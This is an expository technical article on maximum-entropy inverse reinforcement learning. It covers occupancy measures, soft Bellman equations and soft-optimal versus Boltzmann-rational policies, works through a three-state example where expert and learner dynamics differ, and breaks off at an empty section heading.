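# Soft-optimal policies in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and imitation when the environment model is wrong

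## Learning from an expert: environments, policies and occupancy measures

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a number for each situation an agent can be in, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, a learner observes an expert performing the task and must then act well under a reward that nobody has specified.

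Driving is the usual example of a task that is much easier to demonstrate than to specify. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) remarked that they could drive competently but did not believe they could state the weights on these factors.

According to Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning today selects the most random behaviour that still agrees with the expert's. The result is a soft-optimal policy, which maximises reward plus the randomness of its own choices. Almost all such methods assume that the expert and the learner act in the same environment. This assumption fails, for example, when a car learns from demonstrations on another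 car with different technical characteristics.

### Copying actions

The direct way to imitate is to skip the reward. Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as labelled data, with the state as input and the expert's action as label, and fits a policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each state) by supervised learning. In its simplest form, for a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ and a set $D$ of demonstrated pairs, the loss is

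$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right].$$

The loss is low when the policy gives high probability to the expert's actions in the states the expert reached. It does not depend on what the policy does in other states. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy runs by itself.

The learner's errors compound because a small mistake takes it to a state the expert rarely visited, where it has little data to learn from and is more likely to make another. Suppose the learner errs with probability $e$ at each of $H$ steps, and its first error can ruin every later step. An error at step $t$ can then lose up to $H-t+1$ steps of reward, so the expected loss can grow like $eH^2/2$ instead of $eH$. A theorem in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*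 (2026) shows that the error can grow even faster, as $2^H$, for a policy that meets a standard supervised-learning bound.

How much this matters depends on the setting. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the problem as milder when states and actions are discrete, where changing the loss function may remove the harmful dependence on the horizon, and says the exponential cases occur in continuous control. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found strong dependence on the horizon in its own cloning experiments, but suggests that the main cause may be a policy class too limited to represent the expert, more than a shortage of data. DAgger is a standard remedy. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, one runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the correct action in the states it reached,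 adds the answers to the data and retrains. This requires access to the expert during training, but often only a fixed set of demonstrations is available.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the record and then optimises it. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that this avoids compounding error because the method ranks whole trajectories, whereas cloning fits single decisions. However, many algorithms require a lot of computation because they solve a full reinforcement learning problem at every update of the reward. Learning a reward is also preferable when the two environments differ, because the right action in a state depends on what the action does there. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, therefore make the reward depend only on the state.

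### Environments, policies and return

An environment is a Markov decision process without its reward: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$, a starting distribution $P_0$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Demonstrations come from the expert environment $M^E$, with dynamics $T^E$. The learner acts in the learner environment $M^L$, with dynamics $T^L$. The two share everything else, and the size of the dynamics mismatch is

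$$d = \max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\left|T^L(s'\mid s,a)-T^E(s'\mid s,a)\right|,$$

the largest L1 distance between next-state distributions. It lies between 0 (no mismatch) and 2 (some action leads to entirely different states in the two environments).

With a reward $R(s)$ on states, the return of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $M$ is its expected discounted total,

$$V_M^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\;\middle|\;\pi, M\right].$$

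A hard-optimal policy has the highest return possible in $M$. A policy is only a rule from states to actions, so one can run the same policy in either environment, but it will generally earn a different return in each.

### Occupancies

Most of the theory replaces policies by the visits they produce. The state occupancy of $\pi$ in $M$ is

$$\rho_M^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s\mid\pi,M).$$

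If the process stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at every time step, including the first, then $\rho(s)$ is the probability that it stops in $s$. The state-action occupancy, $\rho(s,a)=\rho(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$, is the corresponding frequency for state-action pairs. Some works leave out the factor $1-\gamma$, so their occupancies sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of 1.

Exchanging the order of summation in the definition of return gives

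$$V_M^\pi = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s \rho_M^\pi(s)R(s).$$

Return is linear in occupancy, so for a fixed state reward, two policies with the same state occupancy have the same return, even if they choose different actions and run in different environments.

Large problems have too many states to count one by one, so Abbeel and Ng describe each state by a short vector of features $\phi(s)$ and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. A policy's feature expectations are $\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)]$, and its return is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If every state has its own indicator feature, $\mu$ is $\rho/(1-\gamma)$, so matching occupancies is the most detailed case of matching features. With fewer features, the match is coarser. One of their test grids had 16,384 cells but only 64 features, one for each block of 256 cells.

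Which vectors can be occupancies? Start from the definition and separate the first time step from the rest. The first contributes $(1-\gamma)P_0(s)$. For any later step, the process must have been in some state $s'$, taken some action $a'$ and moved to $s$, so

$$\Pr(s_{t+1}=s)=\sum_{s',a'}\Pr(s_t=s',a_t=a')\,T(s\mid s',a').$$

Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t+1}$ and summing over $t$ turns the right-hand side into $\gamma$ times an occupancy. The result is the Bellman flow constraints:

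$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)P_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}T(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a'),\qquad \rho(s,a)\ge 0.$$

The left side measures how often the agent visits $s$, and the right side measures how often it arrives there, either by starting in $s$ or by moving from a previously visited state. The constraints contain $T$, so each environment has its own set of possible occupancies.

The converse also holds: every vector $x$ that satisfies the constraints is the state-action occupancy of a policy, and one can read the policy off as

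$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')}.$$

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, give a direct proof. Substituting this $\pi$ into the flow constraints shows that $x$ solves the linear system

$$x(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\Big[(1-\gamma)P_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}T(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\Big].$$

The true occupancy of $\pi$ also solves it, so we only need to show that the solution is unique. They do this by showing that the matrix of the system is invertible. A shorter proof takes the difference $\delta$ of two solutions. The starting term cancels, and since the probabilities $\pi$ and $T$ each sum to 1, summing absolute values gives $\sum|\delta|\le\gamma\sum|\delta|$. Since $\gamma<1$, it follows that $\delta=0$.

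The formula for $\pi$ divides by zero in states that the policy never visits. Policies and occupancy measures therefore correspond one to one only on visited states, and changing the policy elsewhere doesn't affect the occupancy measure. State occupancy alone determines even less about the policy, since two actions with the same effect produce the same state occupancy.

The flow constraints are linear, so any weighted average of occupancies from one environment is also an occupancy in that environment. Syed and colleagues use this to replace a randomised mixture of policies with a single policy that has the same return.

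### A three-state example

Viano and colleagues use a small environment that is easy to work out by hand. The process starts in $s_0$, with reward 0. Action $a_1$ leads to $s_1$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise to $s_2$. Action $a_2$ always leads to $s_2$. Both $s_1$ and $s_2$ are absorbing, meaning the process never leaves them. The reward is 1 for each step in $s_1$ and −1 for each step in $s_2$. Both actions remain available in these states but don't affect the next state. Their availability will matter once random choices carry a bonus.

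Let $\gamma=1/2$, with $\varepsilon=0$ for the learner and $\varepsilon=0.2$ for the expert. The dynamics differ only for $a_1$ in $s_0$, where the next-state probabilities for $(s_1,s_2)$ are $(1,0)$ in the learner's environment and $(0.8,0.2)$ in the expert's, so $d=0.2+0.2=0.4$.

Take the policy that always chooses $a_1$ in $s_0$ and tosses a fair coin between the actions everywhere else. The process is in $s_0$ only at time 0, so $\rho(s_0)=1-\gamma=1/2$ in both environments. The flow constraint for $s_1$ is

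$$\rho(s_1)=\tfrac12\left[(1-\varepsilon)\cdot\tfrac12+\rho(s_1)\right],$$

which gives $\rho(s_1)=(1-\varepsilon)/2$. The remainder, $\varepsilon/2$, falls on $s_2$. Splitting the visits to $s_1$ and $s_2$ equally between the two actions gives the full picture.

| Quantity | Learner environment | Expert environment |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho(s_0,a_1)$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $\rho(s_0,a_2)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $\rho(s_1,a_1)$ and $\rho(s_1,a_2)$, each | 0.25 | 0.20 |
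| $\rho(s_2,a_1)$ and $\rho(s_2,a_2)$, each | 0 | 0.05 |
| Return, $2[\rho(s_1)-\rho(s_2)]$ | 1 | 0.6 |

The policy is hard-optimal in both environments, since $a_2$ leads to a return of −1 in either, but its occupancies and returns differ between them. One could recover the coin toss in $s_2$ from the occupancies in the expert environment, but not from those in the learner environment, because the policy never reaches $s_2$ there.

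### Many rewards for one behaviour

Suppose an observer knows this policy perfectly and wants to infer the reward behind it. Any reward with $R(s_1)>R(s_2)$ makes $a_1$ the only optimal choice in $s_0$, whatever the size of the difference. $R(s_0)$ is irrelevant because every trajectory passes through $s_0$ exactly once. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, since it makes every policy optimal.

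More data on the expert's behaviour will not identify the reward, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit this observation to Russell (1998). Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer point out that rescaling a reward or applying potential shaping (adding a function of the current state and subtracting its discounted expected value at the next state) never changes the optimal policy. Other differences between rewards do change the optimal policy, perhaps only in states the expert never visited, and can hurt a learner who ends up in those states.

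Assuming a different kind of expert is also not enough to identify a single reward. An algorithm needs a model of how behaviour depends on reward, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers three, including hard-optimal and soft-optimal experts. Under each model, multiple rewards fit the same policy.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell addressed this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal, then proposed heuristics for choosing one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. The choice becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, but the chosen reward need not be the expert's.

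Abbeel and Ng match the expert's feature expectations instead of trying to find the true reward. If the learner's feature expectations are within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, their returns differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every reward whose weights have absolute values summing to at most 1, so the learner does not need to know which reward is right. The algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls to $\epsilon$ or below. Some mixture of the listed policies then has feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the expert's.

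A test of the method used a driving simulator, with two minutes of demonstration for each of five driving styles. One style, "nasty", meant hitting as many cars as possible. The demonstrator averaged 0.117 on the collision feature, and the learned policy averaged 0.133. The method imitates bad driving as faithfully as good driving, and its guarantee holds only to the extent that the features capture what the expert cares about.

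Feature matching is also ambiguous, because many policies, and many mixtures of policies, produce the same feature counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed this out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They chose the distribution over paths with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness, among all those that match the expert's feature counts. This distribution favors some paths over others only as far as matching requires. When the outcome of each action is certain, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so equally good paths are equally likely and worse ones remain possible.

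The maximum-entropy model was fitted to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gains are modest, though statistically significant. The model also gives a probability for every route, which the maximum-margin method cannot do.

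Ziebart and colleagues handled environments with random transitions only approximately, by assuming that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer explain that, without this assumption, maximising the entropy of a whole trajectory favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, because that entropy includes the randomness of the environment. Causal entropy removes the bias by counting only the randomness of the agent's own choices, each conditioned on what the agent knows when making it.

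## What a soft-optimal policy is

A soft-optimal policy trades reward against causal entropy. In state $s$, the entropy of a policy's choice is

$$\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

It is 0 when the policy always takes the same action and $\log|A|$ when it picks uniformly among $|A|$ actions. With natural logarithms, a fair coin toss has entropy $\log 2\approx 0.693$. The entropy-regularised return of $\pi$ in an environment $M$ adds this quantity to the reward at every step, with a weight $\beta>0$ called the temperature:

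$$V_M^{\pi,\text{soft}}=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\big(R(s_t)+\beta\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\;\middle|\;\pi,M\right].$$

The soft-optimal policy of $M$ maximises this return. The temperature $\beta$ sets the weight of randomness relative to reward. At $\beta=1$, replacing a deterministic choice with a fair coin toss adds as much to the return as 0.693 units of reward. Multiplying $R$ and $\beta$ by the same positive number multiplies the objective by that number, so the policy depends only on the ratio $R/\beta$. This is why Viano et al. and Gleave and Toyer can fix $\beta=1$ and let the scale of the reward vary.

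### The soft Bellman equations

Suppose we already know $V(s')$, the best entropy-regularised return from each possible next state. Taking action $a$ in $s$ and behaving soft-optimally afterwards is then worth

$$Q(s,a)=R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V(s'),$$

before counting the entropy of the choice in $s$ itself. It remains to choose a distribution $p$ over actions that maximises $\sum_a p(a)Q(s,a)-\beta\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$. Let

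$$Z=\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},\qquad g(a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $Q(s,a)=\beta\log Z+\beta\log g(a)$, and substituting this into the objective gives

$$\sum_a p(a)Q(s,a)-\beta\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g).$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{g(a)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. The best choice is therefore $p=g$, and its value is $\beta\log Z$. Together with the definition of $Q$, this gives the soft Bellman equations:

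$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\exp\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=\exp\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}.$$

The ordinary Bellman equations, which describe hard-optimal behaviour, use $\max_a Q(s,a)$ instead of the log-sum-exp. The log-sum-exp is at least the maximum and at most $\beta\log|A|$ above it, and it reaches this upper bound when all actions are equally good.

The odds of choosing action $a$ over action $b$ in state $s$ are $\exp\big((Q(s,a)-Q(s,b))/\beta\big)$. At $\beta=1$, an action is about 2.7 times as likely as another if its $Q$-value is 1 higher, and 148 times as likely if its $Q$-value is 5 higher.

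Economists derive the same formulas without a bonus for randomness. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) connects the formulas to dynamic discrete choice models, in which the agent always takes the action with the highest value, but each value includes a random shock that the observer cannot see. If the shocks are independent and follow a type 1 extreme value distribution with scale $\beta$ and mean zero, the observer sees each action with the probability above, and the expected value of the best action is the log-sum-exp. We therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent values randomness or has private reasons that vary from moment to moment.

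### Soft value iteration

The soft Bellman equations define $V$ in terms of itself. Soft value iteration solves them by starting from any guess for $V$, computing $Q$ from it, taking the log-sum-exp of $Q$ to get a new $V$, and repeating.

To see that this converges, take two guesses $V_1$ and $V_2$ that differ by at most $\delta$ in any state. The transition probabilities sum to 1, so the corresponding $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. Raising any $Q$-value cannot lower the log-sum-exp, and raising all of them by a constant raises it by exactly that constant. Hence

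$$\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q_1(s,a)/\beta}\le\beta\log\sum_a e^{(Q_2(s,a)+\gamma\delta)/\beta}=\gamma\delta+\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q_2(s,a)/\beta},$$

and the same holds with the guesses exchanged. Each sweep therefore shrinks the largest difference by a factor of at least $\gamma$. A map with this property is called a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem says that it has exactly one fixed point, which the iteration approaches from any start. The rate does not depend on the temperature. As *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) notes, it is consistent with that of ordinary value iteration. With $\gamma=1/2$, ten sweeps reduce the error about a thousandfold. With $\gamma=0.99$, the same reduction can take 688 sweeps.

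When the task has a fixed last step, the recursion runs backwards from that step and finishes after one sweep per step, so there is no fixed point to solve for. The resulting policy depends on the time as well as the state.

### Uniqueness and full support

We still need to check that the fixed point is the best achievable value. Let $\pi^{\text{soft}}$ be the policy computed from it, and compare any other policy $\pi$. In each state, choosing by $\pi$ instead of $\pi^{\text{soft}}$ costs $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^{\text{soft}}(\cdot\mid s))$, by the identity used to derive the equations. Adding up these costs along the path of $\pi$ gives

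$$V_M^{\pi^{\text{soft}},\text{soft}}-V_M^{\pi,\text{soft}}=\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\rho_M^\pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi^{\text{soft}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The right side is never negative, so no policy does better. It is zero only if $\pi$ agrees with $\pi^{\text{soft}}$ in every state that $\pi$ visits. States that no policy can reach from the starting distribution don't affect this score, so the soft-optimal policy is unique only if we require it to be best from every state. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) proves uniqueness in this stronger sense for any strongly convex penalty on the action distribution, such as negative entropy.

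In a given environment, each reward has only one soft-optimal policy, which makes soft-optimal policies convenient models of an expert. Hard-optimal policies may not be unique, because when two actions tie, any mixture of them is optimal.

The soft-optimal policy also gives every action a positive probability, since an exponential is never zero. Gleave and Toyer point out that any set of demonstrations is therefore possible under the model, however clumsy, and that an expert's lapses can be modelled as random mistakes. This matters because people often deviate from the optimum in complex tasks. Under a hard-optimal model, one wrong move would rule out a reward altogether. The positive probabilities depend on the choice of entropy. Geist and colleagues also cover Tsallis entropy, another measure of randomness, which can give some actions probability zero.

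### The same policy from occupancies

One can also find the soft-optimal policy by searching over occupancies. Since $\rho(s,a)=\rho(s)\pi(a\mid s)$, the objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\left[R(s)-\beta\log\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\rho(s)}\right],$$

subject to the Bellman flow constraints. The reward term is linear in $\rho$. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, show that the entropy term is concave, which is not obvious because $\rho(s)$ in the denominator is itself a sum of the variables. Maximising a concave function under linear constraints leaves no inferior local optimum for an algorithm to get stuck in. The same objective written in terms of the policy has no such guarantee.

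Attach a Lagrange multiplier $V(s)$ to the flow constraint for each state, and drop the common factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\rho(s,a)$ to zero gives

$$R(s)-\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-V(s)=0.$$

This is a rearranged form of the formula for the soft-optimal policy. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, $V(s)$ is the log-sum-exp. The soft value of a state is therefore the multiplier on its flow constraint, which is how much the optimal objective would change per additional visit to that state.

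Neu and colleagues work with average reward per step, but say that the theory extends readily to discounted problems, with discounted occupancies in place of stationary distributions. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the discounted version. The entropy must be conditional, because a bonus based on the joint entropy $-\sum\rho(s,a)\log\rho(s,a)$ would also reward spreading visits across states, and the multipliers would no longer satisfy the soft Bellman equations.

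### What softness costs

How much reward can an agent lose by being soft? Let $\pi^*$ be a hard-optimal policy of $M$. Entropy lies between 0 and $\log|A|$ at each step, so the total bonus lies between 0 and $\beta\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

$$V_M^{\pi^*}\le V_M^{\pi^*,\text{soft}}\le V_M^{\pi^{\text{soft}},\text{soft}}\le V_M^{\pi^{\text{soft}}}+\frac{\beta\log|A|}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first inequality holds because the bonus is never negative, the second because $\pi^{\text{soft}}$ maximises the entropy-regularised return, and the third because the bonus for $\pi^{\text{soft}}$ is at most $\beta\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$. The soft-optimal policy therefore loses at most this much ordinary return. Geist and colleagues prove a general version, in which the range of the penalty replaces $\beta\log|A|$. All four quantities are defined in the same environment, so the bound does not apply to a policy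 that is soft-optimal in one environment and runs in another.

The bound allows a loss of $\beta\log|A|$ in reward per step, which often overstates the actual loss. In a repeated choice between two actions whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, the loss per step is $\Delta/(1+e^{\Delta/\beta})$. This never exceeds $0.28\beta$, whereas the bound allows $0.69\beta$. As the number of actions grows, the worst-case loss approaches the bound, because many poor actions can together take a large share of the probability even when each is unlikely.

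As $\beta$ goes to zero, the entropy term vanishes and the soft values approach the hard-optimal ones. As $\beta$ grows, the reward matters less, and the policy approaches the one with the highest causal entropy. If every state has the same number of actions, that policy picks actions uniformly at random.

Neu and colleagues tested an agent on a grid with rewards of 5, 50 and 200, the larger ones farther away. The agent had to learn the dynamics from its own attempts. Every algorithm they tried failed to reach even the middle reward at very high temperatures, and settled on it too early at very low ones. Soft value iteration with a fixed temperature never obtained the optimal policy. The agent was exploring as well as planning, so these results don't isolate the loss caused by softness, but they do show why practitioners often lower the temperature over time. Geist and colleagues analyse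 another remedy, a penalty on the distance from the previous policy, which fades as the policy settles.

### The three-state example

In the three-state environment, only $a_1$ can lead to the good state $s_1$ instead of the bad one, $s_2$, and it does so with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Keep $\gamma=1/2$ and take $\beta=1$. In $s_1$ the agent tosses a fair coin between two equivalent actions and collects a bonus of $\log 2$ at every step:

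$$V(s_1)=1+\log2+\tfrac12V(s_1),\quad\text{so}\quad V(s_1)=2+2\log2\approx3.386.$$

Similarly, $V(s_2)=-2+2\log2\approx-0.614$. The bonuses cancel in the difference, which is 4. In $s_0$,

$$Q(s_0,a_1)-Q(s_0,a_2)=\tfrac12(1-\varepsilon)\big(V(s_1)-V(s_2)\big)=2(1-\varepsilon),$$

so the probability of $a_1$ is the logistic function of $2(1-\varepsilon)$, that is, $1/(1+e^{-2(1-\varepsilon)})$. In the learner environment, where $\varepsilon=0$, this is 0.881. In the expert environment, where $\varepsilon=0.2$, it is 0.832. The hard-optimal policy takes $a_1$ with certainty in both.

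A soft-optimal policy therefore contains information about the dynamics for which it is optimal. Its action probabilities show how much better one action is than another, while a hard-optimal policy shows only which is best, and that margin depends on where the actions lead. Someone who knew the reward and the temperature could recover $\varepsilon$ from the expert's choices, because the log-odds of 0.832 are 1.6, and solving $1.6=2(1-\varepsilon)$ gives $\varepsilon=0.2$. Someone who wrongly assumed $\varepsilon=0$ could explain the same choices by rewards of 0.8 and −0.8 instead of 1 and −1. Viano and colleagues bound how much a soft-optimal policy can change when the dynamics change.

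At temperature $\beta$, the probability of $a_1$ is the logistic function of $2(1-\varepsilon)/\beta$. The loss in the table is the hard-optimal return of 1 minus the return of the learner environment's soft-optimal policy in that environment.

| Temperature $\beta$ | Probability of $a_1$, soft-optimal in learner environment | Probability of $a_1$, soft-optimal in expert environment | Loss in learner environment | Bound on the loss |
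|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9997 | 0.9983 | 0.0007 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.961 | 0.036 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.832 | 0.238 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.690 | 0.538 | 2.77 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.900 | 13.86 |

As the temperature $\beta$ approaches zero, the loss falls roughly as $2e^{-2/\beta}$, much faster than the bound. At high temperatures the loss levels off near 1, which is the loss from choosing each action in $s_0$ with equal probability, while the bound keeps growing. The effect of the dynamics on the policy is clearest at moderate temperatures, because near zero both policies almost always take $a_1$, and at high temperatures both approach equal probabilities.

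A soft-optimal policy also need not have the highest return, even among soft policies. In the expert environment, the soft-optimal policy has a return of 0.331. The policy that is soft-optimal in the learner environment would have a return of 0.409 in the expert environment, because it takes $a_1$ more often. But its entropy-regularised return there is 0.009 lower, because the extra reward is slightly smaller than the loss in the entropy term.

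### Softmax over ordinary values

A similar-looking policy also goes by the name "softmax". The Boltzmann-rational policy first solves the ordinary problem, with no entropy term, and then randomises over the resulting hard-optimal values $Q^*$:

$$\pi^{\text{B}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\beta)}{\sum_{b}\exp(Q^*(s,b)/\beta)}.$$

It uses action values that assume perfect choices later, although it also randomises in later states. The soft-optimal policy uses values that include its own later randomness and the bonus for that randomness. In the three-state example, the two policies are the same because the future bonuses are equal in $s_1$ and $s_2$ and cancel.

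They come apart when some states offer more choice than others. Suppose an agent must choose between two absorbing states with equal rewards. State $x$ has two actions, which both stay in $x$, and state $y$ has only one. The ordinary values are equal, so the Boltzmann-rational policy picks each state with probability 1/2. The soft-optimal agent collects an extra $\beta\log2$ at every step in $x$, and the difference between its two $Q$-values is

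$$(\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots)\,\beta\log2=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\beta\log2.$$

At $\gamma=1/2$ this equals $\beta\log2$, so the odds are 2 to 1 and the agent goes to $x$ with probability 2/3. At $\gamma=0.9$ the odds are 512 to 1, even though the agent's actions in $x$ have no effect.

The temperature has cancelled out, so the probability remains 2/3 however small $\beta$ is. In this example, then, the soft-optimal policy does not approach a uniform choice among the best actions as the temperature goes to zero, although Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) remark in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* that it does. Their remark is true of the Boltzmann-rational policy. In general, the soft-optimal policy approaches the hard-optimal policy with the most causal entropy. This is because, at any temperature, it has at least as much causal entropy as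 every hard-optimal policy. If it had less than one of them, that hard-optimal policy would match or beat it on return and beat it on entropy, so the soft-optimal policy would not be optimal.

An expert may well prefer to keep options open when the actions are real alternatives, but this preference is an artefact if the second action in $x$ is a duplicate label that a programmer happened to include. Splitting an action into two identical copies doubles the odds of choosing it in that state under both policies, but changes the action probabilities in earlier states only under the soft-optimal policy.

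Penalising divergence from a uniform policy instead of rewarding entropy removes the effect. The log of the sum becomes the log of the average, which Geist and colleagues call the Mellowmax operator, and the agent in the example goes to $x$ with probability 1/2. If every state has the same number of actions, this change lowers all values by the same constant and does not change the policy. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the more general penalty of divergence from any reference policy and shows that its optimality operator is still a contraction.

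Soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies satisfy the same bound on lost return, so the bound does not distinguish them. In any state, the average of $Q^*$ under the Boltzmann-rational policy is at most $\beta\log|A|$ below the maximum. The discounted sum of these losses along the policy's path is therefore at most $\beta\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$.

### Causal and trajectory-level entropy

The 2008 model of Ziebart and colleagues assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. Its predictions match those of the soft-optimal policy at $\beta=1$ when outcomes are certain, there is no discounting and the task has a fixed last step. In the example with $x$ and $y$, $n$ choices in $x$ produce $2^n$ equally good action sequences, against one in $y$, so both models give odds of $2^n$ to 1 in favour of $x$. These odds grow without limit as $n$ increases. In *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games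 and GNEP Framework*, Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024) use causal entropy for problems without a last step because the distribution over infinite paths is ill-defined. Discounted causal entropy stays finite, and in the example the exponent $n$ becomes $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

With uncertain outcomes, the two models disagree even over one step. The trajectory-level model multiplies the exponential of a path's total reward $R(\tau)$ by the transition probabilities along it:

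$$p(\tau)\propto P_0(s_0)\prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;e^{R(\tau)}.$$

Consider a single choice between a sure reward of 0 and a gamble with an even chance of +2 or −2. The sure option has weight $e^0=1$ and the gamble has weight $\tfrac12e^2+\tfrac12e^{-2}\approx3.76$, so the model assigns the gamble probability $3.76/4.76\approx0.79$. The soft-optimal policy instead weights each option by the exponential of its expected reward. Both expected rewards are 0, so it assigns the gamble probability 0.5.

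The trajectory-level weights imply that 98% of gambles end in a win. The overall probability of winning is 0.78, although an agent that always gambled would win only half the time. Gleave and Toyer explain the mistake by moving the transition probabilities into the exponent, where a transition with probability $T$ adds $\log T$ to the reward. The model therefore treats a win as something the agent can choose, with a penalty of only $\log 2\approx0.69$ against a reward of 2.

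A different calculation keeps the coin fair but adds the entropy of the whole trajectory, including the coin's, to the reward. An agent with this objective gets a bonus of $\log2$ for gambling, so it gambles with probability 2/3. This bias is milder and has a separate cause, and causal entropy also avoids it.

Large losses have little effect on the trajectory-level model. If the losing outcome is −100 instead of −2, its probability of gambling falls only from 0.790 to 0.787, because the losing path already had little weight. The gamble's expected reward is now −49, and the soft-optimal policy takes it with probability about $5\times10^{-22}$. Gleave and Toyer make the same point with a navigation task, in which an agent can take a slow, safe route to a goal worth 1 or a shortcut with an even chance of ending at −100. The safe route always has the higher expected return, but with strong enough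 discounting the trajectory-level model gives the shortcut a higher probability.

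## How matching an expert's behaviour produces soft policies

Suppose a learner acts in the same environment $M$ as an expert and knows how often the expert visits each state. Often more than one policy reproduces those visits. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning chooses the most random of them:

$$\max_\pi\; H(\pi)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\;\middle|\;\pi,M\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_M^\pi(s)=\rho^E(s)\ \text{for every state }s.$$

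Here $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy of the policy and $\rho^E$ is the expert's state occupancy. The problem contains no reward, but solving it produces a reward and the soft-optimal policy for that reward.

Viano and colleagues use this version. The constraint can instead match feature expectations, $\mu(\pi)=\mu(\pi^E)$, where $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy. Gleave and Toyer credit the method to Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, who introduced it in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010) for a more general setting, where features are defined on whole trajectories and the dynamics can depend on the past.

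### What the constraint leaves open

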